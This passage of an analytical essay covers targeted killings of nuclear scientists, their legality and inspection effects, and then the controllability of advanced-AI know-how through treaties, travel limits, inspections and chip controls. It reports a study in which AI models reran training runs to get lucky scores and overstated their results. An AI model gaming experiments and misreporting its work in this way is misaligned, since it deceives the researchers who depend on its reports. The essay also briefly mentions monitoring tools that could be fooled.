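Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it. They also conclude that a public backlash may strengthen the government and make it want the weapons more. Jordan's Georgia Tech CV lists the paper behind these findings as work in progress.

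Data like these can show how often states use the method, but they are weak evidence of its effects. States target the programmes that worry them most, which are likely to be the most determined and might have continued whether or not the method worked. The attackers usually apply sanctions, sabotage or bombing at the same time. The 100 cases also come from only nine programmes, so they amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests.

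Even the number of scientists killed is uncertain, because most of the attacks were covert. Jordan and Whitlark count ten killed in Iran's programme between 2007 and the June war, while the Institute counts six.

Soon after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's weapons work, in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and less monitoring unless the country got relief from sanctions. Agahi treats this as evidence that assassination fails. But Iran already had a grievance over the sanctions, and the killing may only have been the occasion for the law. The effect of Israel's campaign against the German engineers in Egypt is similarly hard to judge, because unpaid salaries and better offers at home also gave them reasons to leave.

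### When a scientist is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. According to the Associated Press report in Arab News, a scientist might lose that protection by belonging to the armed forces or by taking a direct part in hostilities.

Some of the dead may have belonged to the armed forces. Seddighi Saber was reportedly a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards, and Western officials described the nuclear engineer Abdolhamid Minouchehr as a member of the armed forces. Abbasi-Davani had joined the Guards after the 1979 revolution but was later a professor and a member of parliament. Neither past service nor a civilian job with the defence ministry makes someone a soldier.

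Direct participation is harder to establish. In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross generally treated weapons research as too far removed from the eventual harm to count, though it noted that some experts had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons scientists in the Second World War. The guidance does not bind states. Zarka argued that Israel had killed these men for making a weapon, not for knowing physics. But American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not actively building a bomb, which weakens the claim that the scientists were taking part in hostilities.

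Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considers the Iranian scientists legitimate targets because they were helping a government that calls for Israel's elimination. He adds that Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the Manhattan Project's scientists. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the law allows such killings. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law at Emory University, declined to reach a conclusion without knowing what each man did and what intelligence Israel had. Her caution is sensible because the answer may well differ from one man to the next.

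Even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A first attack on Seddighi Saber killed his 17-year-old son. A later strike killed Seddighi Saber himself and destroyed four homes, and a local official cited by Airwars counted nine dead and 33 injured. Attacking people in their homes at night made such deaths easy to foresee. The dispute over effectiveness also affects this legal test, because the military advantage is smaller if a deputy can soon take over.

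### What inspectors lost

In the summer of 2025 a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA until Iran had assurances that its nuclear sites and scientists would be safe. More than a year later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency could not verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which it should check every month. The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September 2026.

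Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack. It also complained about the $20 million reward and asked the agency to keep its information confidential. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's envoy replied that they were blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

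The killings probably did less than the bombing to close the sites, but they matter more for interviews. Iran had refused for years to let the IAEA meet Fakhrizadeh, saying that contact with inspectors could lead to his assassination, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Four ways the killing of Iran’s nuclear scientist will undercut US* (2020). In 2011 diplomats reported that Iran would also keep inspectors from meeting another weapons expert, Asghar Hashemitabar. The excuse was convenient for a government with something to hide, but both men later died in attacks. If the agency now asks for a list of key staff, as it did in Iraq, Iranian officials can call it a target list, and many of their scientists will believe them.

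Iran was unlikely to let Abbasi-Davani or Tehranchi speak freely, so inspectors lost little testimony in the short run when they were killed. A new government might have let them talk. After Saddam Hussein and Assad fell, investigators needed people like them to explain what the old programmes had done and where to look for what was left.

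## Whether the know-how behind advanced AI can be controlled

Some researchers want governments to halt work on the most advanced AI. A government that agreed would face much the same problem as the victors in Germany and Iraq, because it could shut down the machines but the people who know how to build AI would remain. However, AI researchers store much of their knowledge in files, including some AI models that can now do part of the research.

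An AI company makes a model by running a learning program over a huge amount of data on thousands of specialised chips. This produces a file of numbers called the model weights. The company then trains the model further, in a stage called post-training, to improve its behaviour and teach it skills such as programming. At every stage, researchers choose data and methods, run experiments and investigate failures. They call the amount of calculation all this takes "compute".

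### Where the know-how is

| Place | Who holds it | How easily others can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' heads | Probably tens of thousands of people, many of them at private companies | Slowly, by hiring them or working beside them |
| Code, data and training methods | The company that developed them | Quickly, once somebody has access |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | As quickly as any large file |
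| Published papers | Everyone | Freely, but using them takes skill |

The estimate of tens of thousands comes from Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose staff have drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI. His range runs from thousands of people, counting only the leading companies' technical staff, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. By comparison, Iraq's chemical weapons programme had at most 2,000 people. Nobody knows how many AI researchers are indispensable to a leading company.

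Researchers' knowledge is partly tacit and partly just secret. A researcher may have a feel for which experiments are worth running but be unable to explain it to a newcomer. The same researcher could tell a friend over lunch that one method worked and three others did not. Scher warns that secrets about algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns, are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. He also doubts that company security would withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

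A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can let people use the model without giving them a copy. Other developers publish their weights, and nobody can take them back once thousands of people have downloaded them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best downloadable model now scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If the gap is similar in other fields, a government that secured the leading companies' weights would protect a lead of about half a year.

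Somebody who downloads a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but the weights don't include instructions for training a better one. Papers come closer to such instructions, and they are the kind of widely spread explicit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to survive almost anything. Scher thinks that if the leading groups stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind those groups.

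### How much is still tacit or secret

AI companies have some know-how that their competitors lack. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of the difference in their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning came from compute, from progress across the whole field and from the company that built the model. The company accounted for 14 to 18 per cent. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Among the most capable models, company secrets mattered less, and compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

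Models from the same company also differed greatly in efficiency. At the major developers, a model near the top of the range turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom, after allowing for company and release date. Some of this gap is due to specialisation, since a model tuned for one job may do badly on a general test. But some of it probably reflects trial and error, which suggests that even the companies have no reliable method for making models efficient.

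These figures don't measure what beginners would achieve with the same chips, because the developers in the study already had people who could train a model. An experiment by Epoch AI, a research group, better separates written knowledge from skill. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a better post-training method. Human researchers had recently published one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

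GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that some would score well by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

Epoch then tested models that knew about the human method. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

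This resembles what happened when Soviet scientists received a description of the American bomb and still needed four years to build one. But Epoch tested only one method, and the test measured the skill of AI models. A competent human team might have had little trouble with the same paper.

In a similar test with people, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. But with nine successes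 in total, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models are now well over a year old. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that text can't.

AI research requires no manual skill, since researchers write code and read results on a screen. The tacit knowledge involved is mostly judgment, which people probably acquire faster when they get quick feedback, and a small AI experiment can show within hours or days whether an idea works. There is some evidence for this from China. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, says that much of the country's AI elite developed only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. American bomb designers, by contrast, took perhaps ten years to train fully. A country that lost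 its best AI researchers might therefore replace them in a few years, if it still had chips and someone to teach the newcomers.

### Skill that moves from people into files

AI companies are also handing research to their own models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes Claude and the Fable models. According to METR's November report, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

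The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model by itself, from a rather vague instruction. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about where research should go next. That figure may understate people's role, because the few decisions left to them may be the ones that matter most. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which leading models did badly at open-ended research, though it is not clear that this weakness is holding back progress.

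Earlier machines also took over skilled work, such as copying DNA, which once depended on technicians with exceptional manual skill. But a laboratory that buys such a machine still needs somebody to decide what to do with the DNA. A model that can plan experiments as well as run them takes over some of that judgment too. MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea that a society could lose a skill by not using it for long enough does not apply to skill stored in a model's weights, which is not lost when people retire or stop practicing.

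Detaining or killing researchers would also achieve less, because their employer would still have the weights, the code and the records of past experiments. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need only chips and a capable model. Copies of such a model would be harder to find than human researchers. But a government could monitor AI systems far more closely than it could ethically monitor people, and with fewer legal objections.

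### Hiring researchers and keeping them from rivals

The occupying powers had authority over the German scientists they recruited, but no government has that kind of authority over another country's AI researchers. Many of these researchers work for private companies and can resign when they like. A government can make immigration easier or harder, but companies choose whom to hire.

A company can also try to buy a whole team, which matters if skill depends on people being used to working together. The American company Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI start-up in Singapore with Chinese roots. China's government blocked the deal in April 2026. According to Bloomberg, the acquisition had made Chinese officials more worried about losing technology and people.

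In the United States, the argument is about security inside AI companies. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American companies can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet staff according to the risk each person poses. Project Paperclip faced a similar choice, although its investigators were asking about a Nazi past, while a modern employer would worry about spying or pressure from a foreign government. Excluding foreigners would protect a company's secrets better than vetting them, but would leave good researchers to its rivals. A state that wants to keep expertise from its rivals should therefore want its companies to hire talented foreigners even if the companies could manage without them.

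Recruitment has the same drawback as in the 1940s, when the British chiefs of staff worried that German specialists would go home knowing British methods. A researcher who returns to Beijing after five years at a leading American company probably knows more than when they arrived. Also as in the 1940s, the people a company hires continue to do the work, which suits a government that wants its country to lead in AI but doesn't help one that wants development to stop.

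### Travel limits, export rules and research bans

Since early 2026, China has required leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives now need approval too, even for a short holiday. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, notes that the country already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and the heads of state companies. The policy is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. Bloomberg's anonymous sources expect the list of names to grow.

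ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that since 15 September, public border rules have allowed Chinese authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country who have broken technology export rules and thereby endangered industrial or technological security.

China's travel limits on its researchers will probably work better than Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles, because China's government wants to keep them in the country. Under Article 179, the Allies had to rely on a German government that did not want to keep its military experts at home. China's limits still leave large gaps, since DeepSeek has published the weights of some of its models and anyone abroad can download them without contact with its engineers. Bloomberg also suggests that ambitious specialists may leave early in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them.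 If so, China would keep established researchers but lose some of the next generation.

The United States has tried to control access to the models instead. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside the United States and abroad, including to the company's own foreign employees. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export, but the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the order the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

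Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that the problem was serious. To comply with the order, it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. During the 18 days of restrictions, foreign engineers at Anthropic could not use the models but retained whatever they knew about how to build them. The order shows that a government can cut off a commercial model within hours, and that a rule based on nationality is poorly suited to a company with foreign staff and customers around the world.

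Employers have their own ways of keeping researchers from competitors, such as contracts that forbid staff to join a rival for a year. But California, where such contracts would matter most, has generally refused to enforce them since 1872.

A ban on the research itself would be closer to the Allies' Law No. 25 in Germany. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty from Scher's institute, would require each country to prohibit and prevent research that advances the most capable AI, but it leaves the penalties open. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Scher guesses that making the work a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

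Even a cut of that size might leave many researchers. If 30,000 people do such work now and effort falls in proportion to their numbers, between 300 and 3,000 would carry on. The United States designed its nuclear weapons in the late 1980s with about fifty good designers. However, the remaining AI researchers would find it hard to work as a team because they would be scattered and hiding from the police.

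The Allies could enforce their ban on rocket and aircraft research partly because engineers need test stands and wind tunnels. AI researchers may need much less. Scher cites an analysis of two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the models' new ideas with less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip. He thinks nobody could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so researchers often need to run larger tests, which are easier to detect.

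A ban in one country would encourage researchers to move to another, like the German rocket engineers who went to Egypt. AI researchers would not even need a factory there. A treaty could reduce this problem only if nearly every country with enough chips to develop advanced AI joined.

### Questioning researchers under a treaty

Recent AI treaty proposals call for the kind of interviews that UN inspectors struggled to get in Iraq. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees for their safety, and that governments offer asylum to whistleblowers. It rates both measures as highly feasible within a year. That may be true of writing the rules and opening an office, but UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body in Iraq, had every legal power it needed in November 2002 and held only 14 private interviews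 before it left.

Scher's list of 28 ways to check compliance also includes interviews, and he suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee them to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But if that country has a secret project, the official it sends would act as a minder, which could defeat the purpose of the interview. The safeguard makes more sense for an employee of an ordinary company, whose government may reasonably fear that foreign inspectors will use the interview to learn trade secrets. A treaty could address both concerns by letting the researcher choose whether an official attends and by limiting the questions to whether anybody has broken the rules.

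Under the Chinese travel limits, a researcher who needs permission to go abroad cannot accept an interview in Geneva without the government knowing, and one whose spouse and children also need permission cannot easily accept an offer of asylum. Scher recommends that asylum guarantees cover the whistleblower's family, but someone would still have to get the family out of China.

Inspectors of AI research would have some advantages over those in Iraq. In the 1990s, interviews worked best when inspectors could compare answers with documents or purchases. AI research usually leaves a detailed trail of code, experiment logs and records of who used which chips, and Scher proposes that companies keep such records and show them on request. If an engineer says that her team stopped training in March, inspectors should be able to check this against the logs of a known data centre. But they would not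 know to ask for records from an undeclared data centre. The team working there could deny that it exists, and honest researchers elsewhere could report it only if they knew about it.

For secret projects, Scher puts more hope in whistleblowers and intelligence services. According to the draft treaty, people working on a secret project may come forward because they fear what they are building, a motive few Iraqi chemists had. Scher would model their pay on the American financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This is better than the bill to admit Iraqi scientists in return for information, because an invented story earns nothing unless it leads to a penalty. But a government running a secret project will not pay a fine, so other states would have to fund the reward and agree on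 what counts as proof.

Some of his other ideas apply to companies that declare themselves. Inspectors could work full time inside them, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned work is going on. This would cost little and make it riskier for managers to lie. AI tools could read a company's code and report nothing but possible violations. They could check far more work than any interviewer, though inspectors would have to make sure that the tools had been given all the code and that nobody had found a way to fool them.

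### What displaced researchers would do

A treaty that stopped the most advanced AI research could affect tens of thousands of people, roughly as many as the weapons scientists whom donors hoped to reach in the former Soviet Union. Those donors worried mainly about poverty, but many AI researchers could find other well-paid work in software, finance or science, so a modest grant would do little to influence them. Frustration is more likely to be the problem. Some of the engineers who went to Egypt could have had good jobs at home but wanted to build rockets or jet engines, and some AI researchers may feel the same way.

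The easiest solution would be to leave AI experts in their current jobs. Under the draft treaty, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could still sell access to their existing models. They would need engineers to run those models and adapt them for hospitals, schools and factories, and customers would pay for that work. The occupiers of Iraq dissolved the weapons scientists' employer before trying to find them other work, a mistake that a treaty could avoid.

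However, an intact company would also keep its skills. Iraqi missile engineers stayed in practice by working on missiles that the UN allowed, and AI engineers would stay in practice by making permitted models cheaper and faster. Research on making AI safe would also preserve these skills, because it often involves training models and studying how they learn. The draft's supporters want a halt only until somebody can build superintelligence safely, so they may not mind if the skills survive. A government that wanted the skills to fade would have to move people into different work, and probably pay them well to accept it.

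Some AI researchers could become inspectors. A person who has trained large models is more likely than a diplomat to notice that a piece of code contains a new learning method. The work would use the researchers' judgment without advancing AI. It would also let them see other companies' methods, so the inspectorate would need strict rules about where they could work afterwards.

### Counting chips instead

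There is a good argument for controlling researchers' equipment rather than the researchers themselves. Know-how is of little use without large numbers of advanced chips, because even an excellent team with a few hundred chips cannot train a model that needs tens of thousands. Inspectors can count chips, and only a handful of companies make the best ones. Pavel Podvig takes much the same view of nuclear material. Mertens and colleagues also support this view for the most capable models. They found that the compute used to train the best models had grown about 5,000-fold over the period they studied, and concluded that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

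Knowing where chips are does not show who is using them. Until recently, Chinese companies could get around American limits on chip sales by renting time on chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access. In November 2026 the American export control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule requiring data centres to get a licence before using advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) adds that the agency also restricted exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers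 there would pass them on. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to know how well it works.

Better know-how also reduces the number of chips a given model needs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. A project that would have needed 7,500 chips at the start could have got the same result in the same time with 1,000 at the end. For one modest level of performance, the smallest models from the major developers needed a fiftieth of the compute used by the first model to reach it. An inspector who looks only for very large data centres will therefore miss more projects each year.

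Scher concludes that a halt would need limits on both chips and research, since progress in one can make up for restrictions on the other. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems become good at research before any treaty exists. A small group might then not need famous scientists or a huge building, because a stolen or downloaded model could do much of the research on relatively few chips.

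Chips are still the best place to start. A government can license their export and inspect the factories without detaining anyone, and a large chip shortage would hold back even the best researchers. But the faster researchers improved their methods, the faster the limit on chips would have to come down.
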